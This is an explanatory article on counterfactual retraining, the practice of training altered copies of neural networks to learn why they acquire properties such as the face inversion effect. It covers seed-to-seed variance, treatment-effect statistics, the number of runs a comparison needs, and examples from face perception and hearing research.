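# Counterfactual retraining: explaining a neural network's properties by training altered versions of it

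## What it means to explain a network by retraining it

Counterfactual retraining is a way to find out why a trained neural network has some property. Researchers train the network again with one part of the training changed, and check whether the property still appears. The property may be a unit that responds only to faces, a grammatical skill, an odd pattern of internal activity or a harmful habit. The method is called "counterfactual" because researchers use it to learn what the network would have been like if its training had gone differently.

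People recognise faces less well upside down than upright, and the drop is larger for faces than for most other things. Psychologists call this the face inversion effect. Networks trained to tell faces apart also do worse on upside-down faces, although nobody programmed them to. The task of telling faces apart may produce this weakness. Training on many upright faces might also produce it, whatever the task. Or the internal layout of such networks may make them bad at inverted pictures of anything. Studying one network cannot separate these explanations, because all three factors are present in it.

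Training more networks can help separate these explanations. Researchers can train a second network with the same layout to sort objects into kinds, then test both networks on the same upright and inverted faces. If the object-trained network shows no special drop in accuracy on inverted faces, the layout alone does not explain the effect. They can then train a third network to sort objects and detect faces, with as much exposure to faces as the face-recognition network had, to check whether exposure is enough to produce the effect. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, made these comparisons and found the face inversion effect only in the networks trained to recognise faces.

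The primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) points out that someone can understand how a system works and still ask why it works that way. The primer's subject is the brain, but the point also applies to artificial networks. A complete description of a face-trained network's inner workings would show how inverted faces lead to wrong answers, but not what in the training produced those workings rather than others.

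### What goes into a training run

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar ones called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Units are arranged in layers. In a network that processes pictures, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for each person the network can identify. Vision researchers often use convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture.

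A network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and which units feed which. People set it before training, and training changes only the weights. The weights start as random numbers, so an untrained network's answers are useless.

Training then makes a very large number of small corrections. The network receives examples from the training data and produces answers, and the computer scores those answers with the objective, the quantity that training drives up or down. For face recognition this is usually a measure of error, often called the loss. The computer works out for each weight whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The optimizer is the rule that turns this information into a change. In the simplest common rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each weight w moves a little way downhill:

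w(new) = w(old) − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Another popular optimizer, Adam, uses running averages of past slopes to give each weight its own step size. Training the same network with different optimizers can produce quite different weights.

Training also depends on random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. A computer generates these from a single number, the seed. Researchers can repeat the same choices by reusing the seed or get a new run by changing it.

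Together, these ingredients make up the training recipe. The term comes from *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), a paper about experiments on very large models that developers adapt to many uses. The paper defines the recipe as everything needed to repeat a particular training run, explicitly including the random seeds. Repeated runs can still differ slightly, for example because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

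Language models follow the same pattern with text in place of pictures. Most current ones are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, attention lets the calculation at one token draw on the tokens before it. The network computes a relevance score for each available token, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. In "The keys to the cabinet are", attention can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The usual objective in the main phase of training rewards a high probability for the token that came next in the text.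 Nobody labels subjects and verbs for the model, so whatever grammar it has must come from some combination of the text, the objective and the architecture. Retraining is well suited to finding out which of these mattered.

### Retraining a network and switching off its parts

A quicker way to investigate a network is to disable parts of it after training, which takes minutes and requires no retraining. A researcher sets the outputs of some units to zero and measures what the network can no longer do. If silencing fifty units ruins face recognition but leaves object recognition almost intact, then those units matter for recognising faces in the network as it currently is.

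Silencing the fifty units does not show where they came from, because the effect is the same whatever their origin. A network might have them because its objective required it to tell faces apart, because the training pictures happened to be full of faces, or because its layout favours specialised groups of units of any sort. To find out which, the researcher has to retrain the network from the start with a different objective, different pictures or a different layout.

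Retraining has the opposite limitation. If a network trained without faces lacks the inversion effect, the researcher has learned something about what produces the effect, but nothing yet about which units produced it in the original network. The two methods can also seem to disagree. Switching off part of a finished network may destroy a skill, while a network trained without that part may acquire the same skill by another route. These results are compatible because the finished network's other weights developed around the part and had no chance to adjust to its loss.

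Machine-learning papers use "ablation" for both procedures, which can be confusing. Ablating a unit means silencing it in a trained network, but ablating a component or a dataset often means training again without it. A data ablation, for instance, retrains the network without a chosen part of the data.

### Measuring the effect of a change

A retraining contrast compares networks trained under the original recipe with networks trained under a recipe changed in one respect. To say how much difference the change made, König and colleagues borrow the language that statisticians developed for medical trials and social experiments. They call the change a treatment and define its effect for a given recipe as

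τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- ψ (psi) is the original training recipe.
- a is the treatment, the change to that recipe, such as replacing face recognition with object recognition.
- y is the outcome, any property of the trained network that someone can measure. For the inversion effect it could be accuracy on upright faces minus accuracy on inverted ones.
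- y(a) is the outcome of a run with the change, and y(∅) the outcome of a run without it. The sign ∅ stands for "nothing", here no change.
- E is the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of runs, and the bar before ψ means "given this recipe".
- τ (tau) is the treatment effect: the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it.

The formula leads directly to what König and colleagues call the ideal experiment, in which researchers train many models with the treatment and many without it, then compare the averages. The control runs, those without the treatment, should match the altered runs in everything except the change under test.

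That condition separates an experiment from a comparison of whatever networks happen to exist. König and colleagues note that recent models with a new architecture may score better than older models even if the architecture didn't cause the improvement, since the newer models also had newer training data. Training both architectures on the same data rules out that explanation.

If ψ includes the seed, E averages over only the small variation that remains once the seed is fixed. But an explanation of why networks process faces as they do should hold for more than one set of starting weights. Researchers therefore usually keep the rest of the training recipe constant, use a different seed for each run and average the results.

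An invented example, simple enough to carry through later sections, shows the arithmetic. A research group trains 20 networks under the original recipe, each with a different seed, and finds some property in 18 of them. It trains 20 more under an altered recipe and finds the property in 6. Let y be 1 for a network that has the property and 0 for a network that lacks it. The average of y is then just the share of networks with the property:

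- original recipe: 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9
- altered recipe: 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3

The two rates differ by 0.6, or 60 percentage points. The sign of the effect depends on which recipe counts as the treatment. If the treatment is the alteration, the estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, meaning the change makes the property rarer. If the altered recipe is the baseline and the treatment is adding the original ingredient, the estimate from the same 40 networks is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. Both descriptions are correct, but readers can't interpret "an effect of 0.6" without knowing which one is meant.

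The 0.6 is an estimate of the true treatment effect, which is defined by averages over infinitely many runs. Another 20 seeds would probably give slightly different counts. The same difference can also come from different pairs of rates. If the property had appeared in 12 of 20 original runs and in none of the altered ones, the difference would still be 0.6, but no network would have acquired the property without the original ingredient, whereas here 6 did. Judging whether an ingredient is necessary or sufficient for a property therefore requires both rates.

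The effect is also specific to a particular recipe, which is why ψ appears inside the brackets on the left of the formula. Removing a set of pictures might eliminate a property in a small network but have no effect on it in a large one. König and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where conclusions about which training data work best can flip when other settings change.

### What researchers can change, and why history can run again

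Researchers can change four parts of the recipe. The face-inversion comparison changes the objective, so that the network learns to recognise objects instead of faces. Researchers can also keep the task and change the data. The study *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* examined a version of AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network for classifying pictures, that was trained with no experience of faces. That version showed no face inversion effect. A third option is to change the architecture, for example by adding layers or removing a type of connection. The fourth is to change the learning rule, meaning the optimizer and its settings, such as the learning rate.

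Changing one of these without changing the others takes some care. Switching a network from recognising faces to recognising objects normally means training it on different pictures, so the objective and the data change together. The extra network with matched exposure to faces controls for this. Deleting sentences from a language model's training text also shortens the text, so a fair control would be to delete an equal amount of other text at random. Changing the architecture may change the number of weights, in which case the same seed no longer produces the same starting weights.

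Biologists would like to run such experiments on evolution but mostly cannot. Human face perception evolved once, over millions of years, and there is no second primate lineage that lived the same way but had no need to tell individuals apart. Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to repeat their evolution in the laboratory, but they can't be used to study face perception. A neural network's training recipe, by contrast, is a set of files, so a researcher can copy it, change a line, and retrain the network from random weights, twenty times if the network is small.

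Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, propose using this freedom in neuroscience, by optimising networks for a task that humans perform and checking when the results mirror human behaviour and brain activity. If a human quirk appears only in networks optimised for one task, that is a reason to think the demands of the task produced the quirk in people too. The inference is uncertain because evolution and childhood learning are different processes from SGD. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, report that optimisation tends to divide networks into specialised parts even without a built-in bias towards particular tasks, but they only conjecture that the same account applies to brains. This uncertainty does not arise when researchers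 want to explain the networks themselves, because they are retraining the same kind of system they want to explain.

Cost limits retraining in practice. Training a frontier language model now takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, according to König and colleagues, and developers make some design decisions at a scale where they can afford to train the model only once. A single run leaves no control run, so the average in the formula has to come from smaller models, models that other people have already trained, or comparisons within the one run.

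## How much networks differ when only the random seed changes

Training a network twice with the same recipe but different random seeds produces two different networks. One may score higher on a test, or have a property that the other lacks. A small difference between an altered run and a control run could therefore come from the seeds alone, so researchers have to compare it with this variation before attributing it to the alteration. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on training a model to reason in a language with little available text, uses runs that differ only in seed as the control condition, to measure how much results vary when nothing else changes. The spread across these runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

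In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (September 2026), a team adapted a model with 7 billion weights using four sizes of training set. With the first seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and the confidence interval for one of the steps excluded zero. The team then repeated all four sizes with three new seeds. The average error scores were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407, which showed no benefit from more data. The confidence interval had accounted for chance in the choice of test questions but not in training.

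### Starting weights and data order

Researchers can vary either the starting weights or the order of the data while holding the other fixed. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, did this with BERT, an early transformer, while training it further on single language tasks. They combined each of a set of seeds for the starting weights of a new final layer (the rest of BERT was already trained) with each of a set of seeds for the data order. On a test of whether sentences are acceptable English, the standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from their average, was 0.090 or 0.095 when only one source varied and only slightly higher, at 0.101, when both did.

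Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found the same overlap in image networks. After full-length training, varying one source of randomness produced as much variation in accuracy as varying all of them. Another of Jordan's experiments suggests that one source is enough because training amplifies small early differences. When Jordan changed a single starting weight very slightly and left everything else alone, pairs of briefly trained networks still disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions.

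Networks trained with the same random seed can still differ, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, includes 24 training runs with every random choice fixed. The networks' weights still differed by about 5 to 6%, although this did not cause the variation in their image-quality scores. The experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) produced identical weights after 10,000 steps on CPUs, which can add numbers in a fixed order.

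Changing the seed setting sometimes varies less than researchers think. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used three seeds in each group, which changed the starting weights but not the order of the data. The paper therefore reports its spread across seeds as a lower bound. Jordan's result suggests that the true spread may not be much larger, but checking this for a new model requires shuffling the data too.

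### Similar scores from different networks

How much the seed matters depends on what researchers measure. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that changing the starting weights or the data order did not affect accuracy on examples like those in training, but both changed how the models behaved on examples of a different kind, and by similar amounts.

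Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained vision networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks classified pictures about equally well, but their middle and later layers represented those pictures in substantially different ways. Neuroscientists had often compared a brain with a single trained network, so they could have got a different result with another seed.

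*Visual perception of liquids*, published the same year, gave a more reassuring result with a different measure. It trained one architecture 100 times on the same pictures, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. It then compared the networks using centred kernel alignment, a score based on which pictures produce similar activity. Activity was very similar across networks, and in the first layer the score was only just below its maximum of 1. The two studies do not contradict each other outright, because they used different tasks and measures. But a claim that some internal pattern "returns" after retraining needs a stated measure of similarity and the value of that measure between two control runs.

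### Fifty language models and two failures

Training a language model many times is expensive, so a few groups have published sets of retrained models for others to use. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 versions of BERT that differ in starting weights and data order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, an existing suite of models that predict the next token. The new runs use nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, bringing the total to ten models per size. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the way the software packed documents into batches.

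Most of what van der Wal and colleagues measured varied little between seeds. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through the same stages of learning at about the same time. However, models with almost the same score gave different answers to many of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured this agreement using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. From about step 10,000 of 143,000 until the end of training, κ between seeds stayed near 0.5.

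Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were outliers whose training error suddenly spiked and whose accuracy dropped. Statistics of these models' weights looked abnormal long before accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of data to predict a run's final performance reliably. Going by these ten runs, a group that trained only one model of this size would have a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier, with no other runs to compare it against.

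Such a run can distort later research too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the same models to trace how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training. The pattern held across ordinary seeds but looked quite different in seed 3 of the 410-million-weight model, which the paper treats as a failed run. Researchers can reasonably exclude failed runs if they fix the rule in advance and apply it to both recipes. But if the altered recipe makes failures more common, that is part of its effect, and excluding those runs would hide it.

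Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the probabilities these models give to the next token. They took five seeds per size and measured the distance between two models, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The distance did not simply shrink during training:

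- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the distance hardly changed.
- From step 16 to 256, the models learned how common each word is and became much more alike.
- From step 256 to about 2,000, they began to use context, each in its own way, and moved apart.
- After that they slowly came together again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

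The models' prediction error fell throughout training, even while the models were becoming less alike. Models trained from different seeds were most alike on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and least alike on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A retraining comparison about rare words will therefore probably need more runs than one about function words, and the seed-to-seed spread measured at one checkpoint may not hold at another.

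Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. This is small by current standards but common in university experiments. Scores varied by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On two tests of finding facts in documents, they varied by up to 9 and 8 points. Scores varied about as much when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Papers on new architectures often report gains of around 2 points at this scale, but a lucky seed could produce gains that large on such tests.

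### Skills that some seeds acquire and others do not

An average and a standard deviation describe a group of runs poorly when most of the runs lie far from the average, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found for some skills in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers up to 35 digits long, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters (a bimodal distribution). One cluster of networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the other had mostly failed.

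The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, as did the accuracy of those runs. But the most common result switched from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see a sudden breakthrough there and conclude that smaller models could not learn the skill, even though some of them had. There was a real minimum below that size. When the researchers varied depth, the first highly successful runs appeared at three layers.

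The random seed also affected which grammatical rule a model learned. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. Under one mixture of training sentences, three-layer models clustered around 70% on a test that separates the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the shortcut. For outcomes like this, the share of runs that acquired the rule, such as the 18 of 20 in the invented example, is more informative than an average score, which would describe none of the six-layer models.

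To save compute on larger models, the researchers took a finished model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further with 80 seeds. When 10% of the new training data consisted of exam questions, some runs never learned the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored 25% or more, at or above the level of guessing. The 80 training errors nevertheless formed a single smooth peak, which shows that runs with similar training errors can differ widely in a particular skill. Because these runs shared most of their earlier training, they are weaker evidence about fully independent runs than the addition and grammar experiments.

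Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause in the ten-seed Pythia models. One of their tasks was to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten models solved it at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but at smaller sizes the models from some seeds never did. When the skill appeared, it appeared abruptly, at a time that varied with the seed and was usually earlier in larger models.

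The jump coincided with a change in attention. To continue a repeated string, a model has to find the earlier copy and attend to the few positions that matter, a pattern the researchers call sparse. Before the jump, the relevant attention was spread almost evenly over the text. Each attention head in a model computes one attention pattern. The researchers copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. Because the two checkpoints were close together, the experiment shows what the model lacked just before the jump, but not why one seed led to the sparse pattern thousands of steps earlier than another.

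The random timing can make comparisons between the original and altered training runs misleading. If a change to the training recipe only delays a skill, and training stops before the skill appears in the altered runs, the change will seem to have prevented it. Comparing checkpoints throughout training, or training for longer, can distinguish a delay from prevention.

### How many runs a comparison needs

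In the invented example, 18 of 20 networks had a property under the original recipe and 6 of 20 under the altered one, a difference of 0.6. The uncertainty from having only 20 seeds of each is:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.12

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 0.36 to 0.84. (A method better suited to small counts gives roughly 0.30 to 0.77.) Forty runs are enough to establish that the change matters, but its size remains quite uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

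Suppose the group had trained one network under each recipe, and the property's true rates are 0.9 under the original recipe and 0.3 under the altered one. The expected pattern, with the property present in the original network and absent from the altered one, would appear with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In the other 37% of cases, both networks would have the property, neither would, or only the altered one would. If the change had no effect and both rates were 0.5, the expected pattern would still appear 25% of the time. Seeing it once therefore favours a real effect over this alternative by only about 2.5 to 1.

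The number of runs needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p and q at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is:

runs per recipe ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The formula gives about 7 runs per recipe for rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and nearly 200 for rates of 0.9 and 0.8. It underestimates the number needed when that number is small, so the first case takes a few more than 7 in practice.

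When a score barely varies between seeds, three runs of each method can be enough to compare them. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a model with half a billion weights, using three seeds for each. The worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on every reported measure. If the methods were equally good, the new method's three runs would take the top three places by chance 1 time in 20, so the ranking is not very strong evidence on its own. The size of the gap is more convincing. On one accuracy measure, the averages differed by 0.042 to 0.050, and the worst run of the new method was more than 0.03 ahead of the best run of the old one.

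The choice of test questions also affects results by chance, and averaging over seeds does not remove this effect. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method accounts for both sources of chance. It repeatedly draws random sets of seeds and test questions from those available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the recipes each time. The spread of these recalculated differences shows how uncertain the original difference is.

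### Pairing runs, and relying on one

Researchers can often estimate the difference between two recipes more precisely, with the same number of runs, by pairing the runs. They train one network under each recipe with seed 1, another two with seed 2, and so on, then average the differences within pairs. If a seed improves the results of both recipes, the shared improvement cancels out. The variance of a within-pair difference is s² + t² − 2rst, where s and t are the standard deviations for the two recipes and r is the correlation between paired results, so pairing helps more as r increases and brings no gain at r = 0.

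The correlation can be low. Jordan made runs diverge by slightly changing one weight, and most changes to a recipe are much larger. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the altered model has a different size, the same seed produces starting weights with no meaningful relation to the original ones. Sharing a seed can still be useful then because it can keep the data identical, which is why Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same seed.

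Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, provide an example where pairing worked. They tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves a language model's later training on text. Most of their configurations had one run each, since the experiments with 3-billion-weight models alone consumed about a trillion tokens. They repeated the most important of these configurations with three seeds:

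| Seed | Average test score without warm-up | Gain in average score | Change in grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |

The gain in the average score is far larger than the variation between seeds. The standard error of the gain, calculated from these rounded figures, is about 0.07 points with pairing and 0.18 without. Any one of the three pairs would have led to the right conclusion. The baseline grammar score, however, varied by 1.6 points between seeds, and the warm-up's effect on grammar changed sign. A group with only seed 1 might have reported that the warm-up harms grammar, and a group with only seed 3 that it helps.

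A study with single runs can therefore make a reasonable case for an effect much larger than the seed-to-seed spread, if someone has measured that spread in a similar setting. Agreement across configurations also strengthens the case. In the main experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues, the warm-up raised the average score in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. If each combination were an independent coin flip, at least 11 increases would occur about 0.3% of the time, but the combinations share test questions and so are not fully independent.

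Averaging several checkpoints of one run is a poorer substitute for training with several seeds. It smooths out fluctuations during training, which were large for grammar. In half of the 12 combinations, the effect at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average over the second half of training. But all the checkpoints share the same starting weights and data order, so averaging them does not remove differences caused by the seed.

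Some groups estimate the spread between seeds from other people's work. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training language models across many machines, uses one seed per configuration because of cost. It reports its errors to two decimal places because a related study found that the error on unseen text had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 across four seeds. This is sensible for an average error, which tends to be stable. It would not work for a skill like long addition, because two networks can have nearly the same error on ordinary text even if only one has the skill.

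## Changing the task: why perception has the quirks it has

When a human quirk appears only in networks trained on one task, Kanwisher and colleagues count that as evidence that the same task produced the quirk in people. The comparison with other tasks matters because a quirk that appeared in every trained network would be no evidence for any particular task. If untrained networks also showed the quirk, it might come from the architecture alone.

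Untrained networks can resemble biological ones. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of AlexNet and recorded how its last convolutional layer responded to faces and to 15 other kinds of picture. Some units still responded selectively to faces. Without an untrained network for comparison, anyone who found such units in a face-trained network could easily attribute them to the training.

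A selective unit may also do nothing useful. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gave The Transmitter an example in *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* Lindsay's team found units in a trained network that fired only for certain objects but had no bearing on how well the network identified things. This is partly why many of the experiments below measure behaviour, such as a network's errors, as well as or instead of single-unit responses.

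### Upside-down faces

Face inversion is the best-studied case. Untrained networks don't show the effect, and neither did Dobs and colleagues' object-trained networks, even those that also learned to detect faces. The effect seems to depend on having to tell faces apart, since a network can detect a face by finding what all faces have in common but must use the small differences between faces to recognise a person. The same held for other human traits, including the drop in accuracy for faces from less familiar races.

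Dobs and colleagues then tested whether the inversion effect was specific to faces. A network they trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars, and networks they trained on inverted faces did worse on upright ones. The inversion effect therefore seems to come from learning fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up.

The reversal also helps with a weakness in the original comparison. Object-trained networks recognise faces poorly, as Dobs and colleagues reported in 2022, so they may have little accuracy to lose when the faces are inverted. They could therefore seem to lack an inversion effect merely because they are bad at the test. Poor performance cannot explain why training on inverted faces reverses the effect, but it remains a concern for any claim that rests only on the missing effect in object-trained networks.

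In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024) separated the effect of what a network sees from the effect of how finely it has to sort it. They took VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on 500 kinds of inanimate object, and trained copies of it further, adjusting all the weights, to recognise objects, bird species, individual people or individual birds. In the most closely matched version of the experiment, each copy learned 30 categories from 100 pictures per category. The test was to decide whether two new pictures belonged to the same category.

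Each network did worse on inverted pictures only for the kind of thing it had learned. The size of the drop, as Cohen's d (the difference in scores divided by their standard deviation), was:

| What the network learned to tell apart | 260 categories | 30 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | not tested | 4.79 |
| Bird species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Kinds of object | 2.53 | 1.84 |

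The drops for individual people and individual birds did not differ reliably, and both were much larger than the other two. This matches some human evidence, since people who can identify individual birds of one species show an inversion effect as large as the one for faces.

The standard deviation used to calculate d comes from 30 batches of test pictures given to the same network and doesn't include variation between seeds, so these values aren't directly comparable with the much smaller ones in most psychology experiments. The ranking is more believable than the exact sizes, because it held with 260 categories as well as 30, and Yovel and colleagues also found a larger effect for faces than for objects in networks trained from scratch.

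Whether the level of sorting causes the difference is less clear. Two birds of one species look more alike than two birds of different species, so the networks that identified individuals also had harder distinctions to learn. The car result also casts doubt on this explanation, because cars produced an inversion effect even though the task didn't require recognising individual cars. A cleaner experiment would label the same bird photographs by species in one training run and by individual in another.

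### How much experience the effect needs

The detection control shows that seeing faces is not enough, but the amount of experience may still matter once a network has to identify people. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, tested this by training 1,224 networks to identify between 2 and 1,000 people, using 1 to 300 pictures of each person. For each combination of number of people and number of pictures, they trained 30 networks if there were up to 100 people and one if there were more.

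They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a network rates a random pair of pictures of one person as more alike than a random pair of different people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The inversion effect is the AUC for upright faces minus the AUC for inverted ones:

| Training pictures | Inversion effect |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
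| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

The effect grew because the networks got better at upright faces while their performance on inverted ones levelled off. Similarly, as children grow up, their recognition of upright faces improves while their recognition of inverted faces hardly changes.

Guy and colleagues conclude that experience alone is sufficient to produce the effect in artificial systems, but all their networks were trained to identify people, so the experiment doesn't test experience without that task. Taken with the detection control, the results suggest that experience makes the effect larger when the task requires telling faces apart. Similarly, adults who see many faces of another age group without having to identify anyone do not get better at recognising them. Researchers can test the role of experience more directly in animals raised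 without seeing faces.

Other quirks of face perception also depend on training. In the Thatcher effect, someone turns the eyes and mouth of a face upside down within the picture. The result looks grotesque upright, but people barely notice the change when the whole picture is inverted. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* turns this into a number that researchers can calculate for any network:

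Thatcher index = (d(upright) − d(inverted)) ÷ (d(upright) + d(inverted))

Here d is the distance between the network's responses to the normal face and to the altered one. A system that only copied each pixel's brightness would score zero, because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change the differences between their pixels. People score above zero. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested three architectures, each trained separately on objects, scenes and faces, and found the effect in the face-trained networks. These networks differed from the others in both their training pictures and their task, so the result doesn't show whether the effect comes from seeing faces or from having to identify people.

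### Echoes, noise and the timing of sounds

Experiments on hearing usually keep the task the same and change the environment in which the network learns it. Indoors, a sound reaches a listener directly, and then its echoes off the walls arrive from misleading directions. People cope partly through the precedence effect. If one loudspeaker clicks and another clicks a few thousandths of a second later, listeners hear a single click from near the first loudspeaker.

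In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted to real-world environments*, Francl and McDermott (2022) trained networks to identify which of 504 directions a sound came from. They placed natural sounds and background noise in simulated rooms and added the distortions that a human head and outer ears produce. A model of the cochlea, the inner-ear organ that splits sound into frequencies, converted the result into the networks' input.

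Although nobody trained them to imitate people, the networks showed the precedence effect and several other features of human hearing. For example, they used differences in arrival time between the ears mainly for low frequencies, and differences in loudness mainly for high ones. When Francl and McDermott trained other networks in simulated environments without echoes, the precedence effect disappeared. Favouring the first sound to arrive is useful only when misleading echoes follow it. Training without background noise, or on artificial sounds, made other aspects of the networks' behaviour less human.

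The networks trained without echoes had the same task as the others, so being optimised for sound localization doesn't fully explain the precedence effect. The effect comes from localizing sounds in places with echoes. Training data can matter as much as the objective, even for a trait that seems to follow from the task.

A similar experiment cast doubt on a textbook explanation of pitch perception. A sung or played note contains a lowest frequency, the fundamental, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of it. People judge pitch much more precisely when a sound contains low-numbered harmonics. The textbook explanation is that the cochlea can separate low harmonics but blurs high ones together.

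Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics in pitch perception*, trained networks to estimate the fundamental frequency of speech and musical notes in noise. The best networks reproduced the human pattern of pitch judgments. The researchers then changed the simulated ear and trained again. Making the cochlea's frequency filters sharper or blunter had little effect on the pattern, contrary to the usual explanation. Blurring the timing of signals in the auditory nerve made the networks' pitch judgments much less human.

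Natural sounds have most of their energy at low frequencies. When the researchers filtered the training sounds to remove this bias, the networks no longer did best with low-numbered harmonics. Networks trained without background noise also behaved less like people. So part of the human pattern probably reflects the sounds people hear rather than a limit of the ear.

Fibres in the auditory nerve fire in step with the sound wave, to within a fraction of a millisecond, but physiologists have long disagreed about how much of that precision the brain uses. Researchers can't raise a person with less precise ears to find out. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding in hearing*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) instead trained separate networks, each with a different limit on timing precision, to localise sounds and to recognise words and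 voices.

Networks with precise timing localized sounds and perceived speech more like people do. However, the tasks differed in how much precision was needed to match human behaviour and in how much improved performance. Studying only one of these tasks would therefore have given a misleading answer about hearing in general.

### A narrow optic nerve

Physical limits can also explain a trait, just as tasks can. Cells that carry signals out of the eye mostly respond to a spot of light with a dark surround, or the reverse. Cells at the first stage of the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Convolutional networks trained on pictures usually develop edge detectors in their first layer and skip the spot-detecting stage, even though they have to recognise objects, as the brain does.

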